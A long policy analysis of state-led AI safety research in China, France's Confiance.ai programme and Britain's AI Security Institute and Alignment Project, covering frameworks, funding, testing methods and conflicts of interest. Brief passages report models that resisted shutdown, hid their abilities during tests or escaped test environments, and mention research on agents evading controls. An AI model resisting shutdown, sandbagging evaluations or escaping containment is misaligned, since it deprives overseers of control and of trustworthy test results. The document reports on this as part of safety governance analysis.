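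One piece of the laboratory's research may already be on its way to becoming a standard. In April 2026 TC260 made assessing "security capability maturity", meaning how systematically an organisation manages security, one of its priorities for the year. The grading scheme that the laboratory presented in July covers the same subject. A standard based on tested research would be a useful result of state-led collaboration. However, the laboratory would have helped to design a measure that it could then apply to its competitors, and its director would have chaired the group responsible for standards. Outside review of the scheme would reduce this conflict of interest.

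### Mobilisation and markets

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told China's top leaders that AI development should make full use of the "new whole-of-nation system", *xinxing juguo tizhi* (新型举国体制). Under this system the party leadership chooses a goal of national importance, and ministries, research institutes and companies work towards it together. Chinese official sources credit it with progress on Covid vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration. The word "new" distinguishes it from mobilisation under the planned economy, since companies and markets now have a part.

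*Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025) describes how the industry ministry turned Xi's instruction into a plan in June 2025. The plan's main purpose was industrial growth, and the ministry promised more computing power, better industrial data, tax incentives and faster use of large models in factories. It also wanted safeguards at every stage of development, including deepfake detection, ethical rules and monitoring of technological risks.

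Johnson argues that the party is making markets serve its long-term aims. Companies that accept its priorities gain access to capital, contracts and state data, and take on obligations in return. A 2025 intellectual property plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute their proprietary technology to national pools and submit disputes to central arbitration.

Such a pool could make a security tool available beyond the companies that built it. But a company that knows it must share may hold back its best work or stay out of the project. It is unclear whether any company has had to pool a security tool in this way. Johnson also forecast more broadly that private developers such as DeepSeek will increasingly take on public duties, but in 2026 the industry ministry still described its approach to AI in manufacturing as market-led.

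The claim that companies lead is compatible with central mobilisation if the state chooses the goals and companies do most of the work. Combining the two is easy when customers also want what the state is pursuing, but harder for research on models that might escape human control, because market demand gives companies little direction there. The whole-of-nation system matters for such research mainly if the leadership decides that AI safety is itself a national goal.

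### The national safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the nearest thing China has to a national plan for safety work. TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that contributors to version 2.0 included state technical bodies, leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two institutions that took part in version 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the regulator, and mentions research institutes and companies only in general terms.

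| Version | What it covers or adds | How it arranges its guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Flaws in AI itself and harms from its use | By role: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and general users |
| 2.0 (2025) | Wider social effects such as lost jobs, and five grades of risk | By stage in the life of an AI system |
| 3.0 (2026) | More on AI agents and on AI in robots and other machines | By stage, from research to everyday use |

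TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) gave developers, service providers and users separate guidelines. It also called for more research on detecting AI-generated content, but did not specify who should do it. Version 2.0 (2025) does less to divide the work among types of organisation. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it replaced the guidelines for each role with technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. This leaves fewer gaps between stages, but if a company and a university are working on the same stage, the framework does not specify which of them should study an unsolved problem.

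Version 2.0 also called for a national system for assessing AI safety. Chinese organisations already test models, but methods for measuring AI safety are immature everywhere. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

Organisations divide the work afterwards, by volunteering to draft standards. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. In May 2026 its working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Companies with large policy teams can join many such groups, but a small research institute has to choose among them. Relying on volunteers is flexible, but no organisation has to take on an unpopular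 subject.

The framework is non-binding guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may use in overseeing AI products. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and they had some evidence for this. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards it would need, and by October 2025 standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force.

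China does not appear to have a national grant programme devoted to AI safety research. Researchers may win money from general programmes for AI and computer science, and the state funds safety work indirectly when it supports laboratories and institutes. Without a separate budget, outsiders cannot tell whether public spending on safety is rising, or which projects the laboratories would have carried out anyway.

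### Fast coordination and scattered responsibility

A state that already supports the main laboratories can assemble experts quickly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a platform for testing and protecting large models in May 2026 with Peking University, three other universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes its work on simulated attacks, defences and inspection of a model's internal workings. Few laboratories are strong in all three. The annual revision of the national framework is also fast for a document with so many contributors.

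There is less evidence that the arrangement pools computing power. The association had none of its own in 2025, and the industry ministry promised more computing power only for AI in general. A laboratory that needs to run many computationally demanding tests may still have to compete for computers with colleagues who are training new models.

The same openness to many institutions has produced overlapping tests. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy each have their own collection. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directed by Zeng Yi, tested more than twenty leading models in early 2026 and found weaknesses in many areas, including the behaviour of autonomous agents. Some duplication is useful while nobody knows which tests predict real harm, because separate teams can check one another's results. It becomes a problem when two tests disagree about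 a model and no institution is responsible for deciding which result to trust.

It is also unclear who would act on an alarming result. Shanghai AI Laboratory could publish it, TC260 could start work on a standard, and the association could inform foreign institutes. The internet regulator and the industry ministry have more power, but each has wider concerns than AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a similar gap in China and the United States, where neither government has yet brought together technical testing, national security authority, industrial policy and diplomacy. China's choice of a network therefore cannot be the only cause of the gap, although giving one institute a clear mandate would narrow it.

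The leadership's priorities affect how much influence this work has. Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* listed uncontrollable AI last among the risks and treated it as a matter for the future. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists disobedient behaviour among the present flaws of AI models. It cites reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems, but it still calls innovation the first priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

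Observers disagree about how much the experts have influenced these changes. Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi might reflect the ideas of the association's founders. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written the same year, argues that academic debate had little effect on policy. New incidents abroad could also explain much of the change in version 3.0, since the drafters cite them directly.

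China's binding 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess their models, but mainly for politically sensitive content. Many leading Chinese developers release their models openly, so laboratories can test those models for other dangers without permission, but only once anyone can download them. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, which the national framework gives laboratories no right to demand.

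## France's Confiance.ai industrial programme

Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust) was a French research programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. Its partners developed methods for building AI that companies can trust in cars, aircraft, factories and other settings where an error could injure someone. It is the closest European match to the Chinese formula: the state set the question, large companies supplied the problems, and research institutes worked on them with the companies' engineers. Unlike 360 and Baidu, which sell AI, most of the companies in Confiance.ai wanted to use it in their own products and factories. This gave them good reason to want strict tests, since they would bear the consequences if a lenient test let a faulty weld through.

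### Partners and money

In July 2018 the French government's Innovation Council chose two "grand challenges" in AI, one on medical diagnosis and one on securing, certifying and improving the reliability of systems that use AI. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, the second challenge funded Confiance.ai, a project on self-driving vehicles, and an effort to bring more French companies onto AI standards committees.

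The programme started in January 2021 with 13 founding partners and a budget of €45 million over four years, as its organisers announced that October in *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021). IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) names the founders:

- nine companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo
- four research bodies: the atomic energy commission CEA, the computer science institute Inria, and the technological research institutes SystemX and Saint Exupéry.

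No university was a founder. Open calls later added more laboratories, start-ups and large companies, bringing the total to nearly fifty partners. The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*.

SystemX, which specialises in digital engineering, led the programme. In 2024 Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired the steering committee and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide the executive committee. The state had chosen the broad question, but companies strongly influenced how the programme addressed it.

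The €45 million came from the government and major industrial companies, according to the programme's successor body, but the programme's announcements give only the total. It is therefore unclear how much the companies contributed or whether the programme worked as matched funding. The state's contribution came first from an innovation fund, which expected to spend about €120 million on all its grand challenges, according to *Funding*, a page from the self-driving vehicle project PRISSMA.

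There is some evidence that companies lacked the tools they needed. In IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*, a Renault expert complained that the AI products on sale relied on services that did not last and often ignored how factories work. Renault wanted ways to check its training data and the robustness of its models. Air Liquide and Naval Group could use the same checks and did not compete with Renault, so sharing them was easier than it would be among rival AI developers.

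### From a company's problem to a shared method

A month after the launch, Mattioli and Gelin (2021) described how the programme divided its work among projects. Some covered data, the design and verification of AI components, and the monitoring of those components in use. Others developed certification methods, wrote a common engineering handbook, or assembled the tools and tried them on industrial problems.

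1. A company brought a use case, with data and a description of what the AI system was for.
2. Company engineers and researchers defined what trust required in that case. They set out the conditions in which the system had to work, its operational design domain, and chose attributes such as robustness or explainability.
3. They built or adapted tools to measure those attributes and tested them on the company's case.
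4. They wrote up the procedure and added it to a common method, with the tools in a shared catalogue.

The second step matters because "trustworthy" is too vague to test. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues argued in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) that developers should identify each attribute of trustworthiness, decide how to measure it, and assign it to a stage of the system's development.

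Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe how to assess robustness, meaning a model's ability to keep performing when its inputs are disturbed. The company first states the largest drop in performance it will accept at a given level of disturbance. An engineer then selects a tool, disturbs the test data and compares the model's results on the disturbed and original data.

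Suppose a model classifies 97% of clear images correctly, and the company will accept a drop of 3 percentage points at a certain level of blur. If the model scores 95% on the blurred images, it passes. If it scores 93.5%, it narrowly fails, and the engineer can reduce the blur until the drop is within 3 points to find how much blur the model can tolerate. If it scores 70%, there is no point in continuing, and the engineer reports the failure.

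Awadid and Robert list seven supporting tools. Most simulate ordinary faults such as camera vibration, dead pixels and electrical noise. One runs known adversarial attacks using open-source software from IBM, and another tests whether an attacker can remove or forge a watermark that shows who owns a model. The programme therefore covered both safety and security, the two meanings of *anquan*, though more of these tools address accidental faults than attacks.

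Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a model will stay within limits. Awadid and Robert caution that this may not be feasible for complex models. Much of the method therefore relies on testing samples, which can reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out.

### Inspecting welds at Renault

Renault wanted AI to check photographs of welds on car bodies. Human operators inspected every weld, partly for legal reasons, which slowed production. Renault had already shown that an AI system could do the task, but its quality managers were reluctant to use one, especially for critical welds.

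The Renault weld inspection system was meant to clear normal welds automatically and leave doubtful ones to the operator. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* sets out the requirements. The system labels each weld "OK", "KO" (defective) or "Unknown", and the operator reviews every weld not marked OK. The system must handle a specified range of brightness, rotation of up to 10 degrees either way, and a shift in position of up to 5 millimetres. Outside these limits it should answer "Unknown". It must never mark a defective weld as OK.

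Renault supplied about 114,000 photographs of 12 types of weld. Only 1.4% showed defects, so a program that always answered "OK" would be right 98.6% of the time but miss every defect. CEA-List, CEA's digital institute, developed a testing tool called AIMOS, which generated photographs with varying focus and exposure and checked whether models still gave the right answers. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports that the team used the results to rank the models by stability, and that Renault planned to build AIMOS into its quality control.

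CEA-List gives clearer figures for an Airbus case, in which the team used AIMOS to test 45 neural networks that help drones avoid collisions. If another aircraft approaches from the mirror-image direction, the network should choose the mirror-image manoeuvre. By this measure, 42 networks were more than 95% stable and the other three were 60% to 70% stable. Engineers can run this kind of test without knowing the correct manoeuvre in each situation, because they only need to check that the two manoeuvres mirror each other.

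In 2025 the programme's successor ran a contest on the weld problem, open to anyone. The contest offered 22,851 of the photographs, including 500 of defects, and prizes worth €8,000 in total, according to its website, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*. The organisers' *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigned a cost to each possible answer.

| Actual weld | System answers OK | System answers KO | System answers Unknown |
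|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |
| Defective | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |

These costs favour caution. If the chance of a defect is *p*, "OK" costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average and "Unknown" costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*). "OK" has the lower average cost only when *p* is below about 0.7%, or 1 in 150.

However, a system can break Renault's rule that no defective weld may pass and still have a lower total cost than sending every weld to the operator. For 1,000 welds with 14 defects, the proportion in Renault's full collection, sending every weld to the operator costs about 20,300, and always answering "OK" costs about 42,400. A system that missed six of the 14 defects and made no other mistakes would cost about 18,600. A company that takes the rule literally would have to set a separate limit on missed defects.

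The final score combined this cost with other measures. Performance counted for 30%, robustness for 25%, recognising unsuitable images for 20%, and well-judged uncertainty for 15%. The remaining 10% covered unfamiliar welds and gradual changes in image quality. The organisers had also planned to score how well a system explained its decisions, such as by showing the operator where a defect was, but the published formula omits this. The organisers tested shifts of up to 20 pixels, although Renault's requirements allow 100.

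The best score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). That is substantial progress for €8,000 in prizes, even though the organisers adjusted the scoring partway through. The organisers considered a system with 2.5% to 5% classification errors worth about 90, so a score of 85 does not show that a system is safe to use unsupervised. Just before the contest opened, human operators were still inspecting all these welds at Renault.

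### Open tools and confidential results

The partners opened their method and catalogue to outside companies and researchers in March 2024. The Cour des comptes counts more than a hundred software components and says their maturity varies. The European Trustworthy AI Association counts 50 engineering tools and more than 130 guidelines, tried on about a dozen use cases, including autonomous landing and predictive maintenance.

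The tools are more open than the evidence that they work. Awadid and Robert report that companies tried the robustness method on welding, demand forecasting and visual inspection, but the detailed results are confidential. They add that feedback from the companies led to improvements in AIMOS. The confidentiality was probably necessary, since companies might not have shared their problems if the results had to be public. But it also means that an outside company can download a tool but has to find out for itself how well it performs.

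The successes that partners published lack useful comparisons. Air Liquide used generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from images taken by the cameras that count its gas bottles, and to make night scenes look like day. It reached a precision above 98% without retraining the counting model. IRT SystemX reports fewer errors on night shifts, but doesn't give the error rate before the change or results from other sites.

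There is some evidence that Confiance.ai's work was used after the programme ended. Besides Renault's plans for AIMOS, a Canadian programme with a similar name agreed in 2024 to share use cases, methods and tools. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for AI on railways, draws on Confiance.ai's definitions. These examples show that engineers know the work, but nobody has published a count of companies that use the tools in production.

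With support from France 2030, the state investment plan, six of the partners spent a year setting up a permanent body to keep the tools up to date. That body, the European Trustworthy AI Association, began in Brussels in September 2025 as an international non-profit organisation. More than 30 organisations had joined by then, including research laboratories from seven European countries and Canada.

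Because the tools are open, companies can use them without helping to fund the association. Members share maintenance costs and receive expert support, training and a say in what to develop next, but it is still uncertain whether these benefits will keep enough of them paying. Five of the nine founding companies (Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) helped lead the set-up year. Their continued involvement is better evidence of the programme's value to them than the statements they made while it was running.

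### What the auditors found

In its one serious criticism that applies to Confiance.ai, the Cour des comptes found that the two AI grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that officials then kept incomplete records of spending and results. The auditors did not separate Confiance.ai's records from those of the other projects. They also did not measure whether its tools made AI systems safer, or whether the companies would have developed them without public money.

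The auditors' other findings concern French AI policy as a whole. The state committed about €1.3 billion to the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, but the auditors could not establish a reliable figure for private funding. The government had announced various figures that were not based on a rigorous method. It then started the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first.

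Under the "Challenges IA", another French scheme, companies and public bodies sponsored AI projects to solve their own problems but adopted the results in only about one case in ten. The economy ministry's evaluators linked this to the lack of rigorous checks on whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use. This supports the case for better testing, and Confiance.ai developed tools for such checks. However, better tests might also have shown that some of the projects did not deserve adoption.

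In *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors examined the European Commission's AI policy, which did not include Confiance.ai. It found that the EU's investment targets were too vague and out of date, and that the Commission's coordination with member states had limited effects. The Commission had increased research spending without attracting much more private money, and had done too little to make sure anyone used the results, as Eunews reported.

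EU auditors raised a concern about records similar to the French one. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the Commission had no accurate overview of the AI projects it funded and did too little to check on them after they ended. Without such checks, a funder cannot tell whether companies use a tool or abandoned it when the grant ran out.

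In November 2024 the member states' governments responded in the Council of the EU's *European Court of Auditors Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). The Council agreed that research programmes need measurable targets, but did not want these to create extra work for recipients. The Cour des comptes says the EU audit contributed to a policy change in 2025, when the Commission announced plans to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment and to encourage more companies to adopt AI. Much of this still depended on the EU's next long-term budget.

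### Language models

Confiance.ai's partners developed most of their methods for systems that classify images, forecast measurements or control machines. In March 2024 they listed generative AI among the subjects for future projects. In June 2026 SystemX started a four-year project to adapt the existing method to generative AI and to systems that combine neural networks with other techniques (IRT SystemX, *Industrial and responsible AI*, 2026). Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales are taking part, along with two smaller companies, the aerospace research agency ONERA and Paris-Saclay University.

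The same general procedure should work for language models. A company can still define what a model is for, set limits on its use and test it against them. One of the new project's use cases is a chatbot that answers questions about past flights. Its developers could require it to decline other questions, much as the weld system answers "Unknown" when a photograph is too dark. They could also adapt the mirror-image test by asking the same question in different words and checking that the answers agree.

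The measurements are harder to transfer. The weld system has three possible answers and each photograph has a correct label, but two long answers can be worded differently and both be right. One of the partners' use cases did involve text, classifying the sentiment of social media posts, but that task also has a short list of possible answers. A general-purpose assistant is harder still because its developer cannot define all the requests it will receive by setting ranges, as one can for the brightness and angle of a photograph.

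None of the seven robustness tools tests whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a risk that China's 2026 safety framework lists. Techniques such as blurring an image will not reveal this behaviour. Confiance.ai's methods are therefore more useful to a company that uses a language model for one narrow task than to a laboratory that wants to know what the model can do.

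France gave that broader task to a separate body, INESIA, which it announced in January 2025. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government centre that studies digital platforms, without creating a new legal entity. The state set aside €36 million to evaluate and secure AI models. By 30 June 2025, it had not committed any of this money or chosen an agency to administer it, according to the Cour des comptes.

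## Britain's AI Security Institute and Alignment Project

In 2023 the British government created a new organisation, the AI Safety Institute, to test the most capable AI models, whereas France divided testing among existing agencies. The institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, also gives research grants. Since 2025, companies whose models it tests have helped to pay for its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project.

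The government leads, as in the Chinese formula, but companies are not the main body. They contribute money, computing time and access to their models, while researchers in universities and non-profits do much of the work. This arrangement suits research with no obvious customer, but it makes the institute depend on the companies it examines.

### From testing models to funding research

Leading AI companies voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and it has far more money than its American counterpart. Its technical staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has priority access to leading models, according to the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*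 (AI Security Institute). With this expertise and access, the institute knows more about the systems its grantees study than most research funders do.

The institute's first grant scheme supported 20 projects on the risks of adopting AI in hospitals, financial markets and power grids. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on security problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

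The AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out rules for the Challenge Fund that give the institute more control over a grant than funders usually have. Only universities and non-profit organisations may apply. A member of staff spends about two weeks helping each shortlisted applicant with the full proposal, and the institute then decides within four weeks. It normally pays monthly in arrears, and only if the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small non-profit may struggle to cover salaries while it waits for payment.

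Applicants must also propose research that would not happen without the grant. Many funders never explicitly test for this "additionality". The requirement is hard to enforce because the institute has to rely largely on what applicants tell it about their other plans.

### The coalition of funders

The Alignment Project is larger than the earlier schemes and, unlike them, uses outside money. Alignment researchers look for ways to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

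| | Backers at the launch | Backers announced in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities, research organisations and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

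OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. The February announcements give no figure for any other partner, so outsiders cannot work out how much companies gave altogether. It is also unclear how much of the total is cash. The project can offer researchers credits for cloud computing and AI models, and several of its backers sell these services.

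In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions. That is a plausible reason for the company to contribute. A common fund also limits free riding if enough companies join, and a government institute is better placed to ask rivals for money than any one of them is.

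But £5.6 million is a small sum for OpenAI, and the contribution brings good publicity. It does not show how much the company would pay for alignment research if the public and charitable backers withdrew.

### How the institute chose 60 projects

The selection took place in four steps.

1. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101.
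3. Its staff worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans, their budgets and their "theory of change", the steps by which the research was meant to make AI safer.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries received grants.

About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, which the institute chose from short applications, and three in five of those shortlisted received money. Working with applicants before the final decision probably improved their proposals, especially those from mathematicians and economists new to the subject. But because staff had helped to write the proposals, there was good reason to have outside experts judge them. The institute's announcement does not name these experts.

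OpenAI has said that its money does not affect which projects receive grants. The figures are consistent with this. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's contribution for about 12 more. If the institute ranked the proposals on merit and funded them in order, OpenAI's money would have increased the number of grants without changing the ranking.

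This protects individual decisions better than the choice of subjects. The institute will probably want the same companies to contribute again, so it might avoid research likely to embarrass them, even if nobody asks it to. Researchers have measured how sponsors influence findings in other fields, but not for this programme.

The advisory board has more definite conflicts of interest. The UK government says the board leads the project. Its seven members include Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Another member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants.

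None of this shows that a board member influenced a grant. The institute says that the reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals, and there are so few leading experts in alignment that a board without any ties would lack much of the relevant knowledge. But the announcements do not explain what part the advisory board played in the selection or whether members stood aside when they had an interest. Publishing the rule on this would take the institute very little effort.

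### What the grants pay for

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system it intends to be safe by design. One part of the system tracks the source and reliability of information on the web so that the model can separate fact from opinion. This should also make the model less likely to pick up undesirable behaviour from what people write online.

The other part divides reasoning between two components. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the exchange. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible. It should not pursue goals of its own, so it would have less reason to deceive anyone. The inspection is the weak point because it helps only if the written exchange reflects what the components actually compute.

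Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are working on the training process. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many sets of numbers can give similarly low errors, and it is hard to predict which set an ordinary optimiser will reach. Two models could therefore do equally well in tests but behave differently elsewhere.

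Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. If a developer could calculate, for example, that 80% of training runs would end in one kind of solution and 20% in another, they could alter the process to make the safer kind more likely. The project will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether this predictability gives practical control. Using that control would still require finding out which solutions are safe.

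A third project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, applies the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Among other things, it examines how developers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

A company might eventually use any of these ideas, but none is a product for sale now. The project also offers successful applicants investment from private funders to develop commercial products.

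It is too early to judge the results. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, and in August the project's website still listed only the amount awarded, with no findings. Some of the work, such as the Stanford experiments, could produce a clear answer fairly soon. Work on the theory may take years to affect how companies build AI, and the institute will then struggle to tell how much of the progress came from its grants.

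### The missing second round

In February 2026 the institute and the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute expected to offer other academic grants and directed researchers to its general grants page.

The institute gave no reason for the change on the website. The money may have run out. In February the government said £27 million was available, and the website later listed the same amount as the total awarded in the first round. If both figures are right, a second round needed new contributions from the institute or its partners. Staff shortages or a change of priorities could also be the reason.

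The gap matters to the researchers the project was meant to attract, many of whom came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science. A professor in one of these fields can use a single grant to try a new subject, but may not take on doctoral students in it without the prospect of further support. The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist also lost the chance to improve their proposals and apply again that year.

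Confiance.ai had a similar difficulty when its state programme ended, but its partners spent a year setting up an association to maintain their work. The Alignment Project's coalition has no comparable successor. The institute may still replace the second round with something better, and more public money arrived in October.

### The October 2026 commitments

On 24 October the government announced a package of AI spending ahead of the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for AI security:

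- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, to test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
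- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to defend networks.

The Treasury did not say how many years the institute's £120 million covers or how much of it will go to grants. The sum is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round, so the institute could fund another round.

Most of the package funds the use of AI to defend against other threats, much like the "security brain" of the Chinese company 360. The institute's share is the clearest exception. The Cyber Shield is closest to the Chinese formula because it includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies. Their tools should also be easier to sell than alignment research.

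Two of the announcements that month also included large non-cash contributions from companies. The table separates these from public money and adds the Alignment Project for comparison.

| Recipient | Public money | Company contribution | Form of the company contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Part of £27 million, amount unpublished | £5.6 million from OpenAI, other amounts unpublished | The government calls OpenAI's share funding |
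| AI Security Institute | £120 million | None announced | |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic | Model credits, computing, access to models and technical support |
| University laboratories and other AI research groups | None in the pledge | $250 million from Nvidia over five years | Computing time |

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation that will work closely with government agencies and seek philanthropic as well as public funding. The new lab will use AI to detect disease outbreaks and other biological threats earlier, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will also study dangers that AI creates, such as making harmful biology easier for people without training.

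OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will share its models and expertise. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, but has said only that it will "look to provide" access to its most advanced models.

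The government said the lab had backing of up to £300 million. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that only a third of this is cash and that the companies' share consists of credits and access. The public £100 million or later donations will therefore have to cover biologists' salaries and laboratory equipment.

A credit usually costs the company that gives it less than its face value, and it is usually worth less than face value to the lab that receives it. Suppose a company charges £100 for model use that costs it £30 to provide. Credits with a face value of £100 million then cost the company £30 million if the lab uses them all, and less if it doesn't. The lab's gain depends on what it would have bought anyway. If it would have spent £20 million on the company's models, the credits free that money for other purposes. The remaining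 £80 million of use has some value, but the lab would not have paid full price for it.

Credits also give the lab's scientists a financial reason to choose OpenAI's or Anthropic's models even when a rival's model, or a specialised one they could run themselves, would do better. Having two large suppliers reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Access to models may be worth more than the credits, because a company may restrict its strongest biology tools to users it trusts, however much others offer to pay. Such access could be very valuable for work on vaccines, where speed matters. The government has not yet explained who will own the results or who will sit on the lab's scientific advisory committee, though it says members will come from universities, industry and charities. If employees of OpenAI or Anthropic join, they should not judge whether their own companies' models were useful.

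### Nvidia's pledge

In mid-October, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, promised $50 million worth of computing a year for five years. It will support research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the computing is for academic laboratories. One year of it has a higher nominal value than the entire first round of the Alignment Project.

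Researchers will access the computing power through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists Imperial College London and BOLD, a laboratory founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London, among the expected recipients. Imperial had not said which projects would benefit. The details were still open when Nvidia made the announcement, and *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) noted that nothing had been agreed.

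Nvidia has a less direct conflict of interest than OpenAI or Anthropic because the institute tests AI models, not chips. Nvidia still stands to gain, because its cloud partners receive the work and researchers who build their experiments on its hardware may keep using it after the five years end.

The pledge could help most with experiments that universities cannot afford, such as running thousands of agents together to see whether they evade controls. It would do little for a project on the economics of incentives, which mainly needs people's time. It is also unclear who will choose the projects. If Nvidia and the laboratories choose them between themselves, the research may be useful, but the government will not be leading it.

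### When access stopped

The institute's access to models proved less secure than its funding in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. A US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, offering it only to a group of American organisations. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

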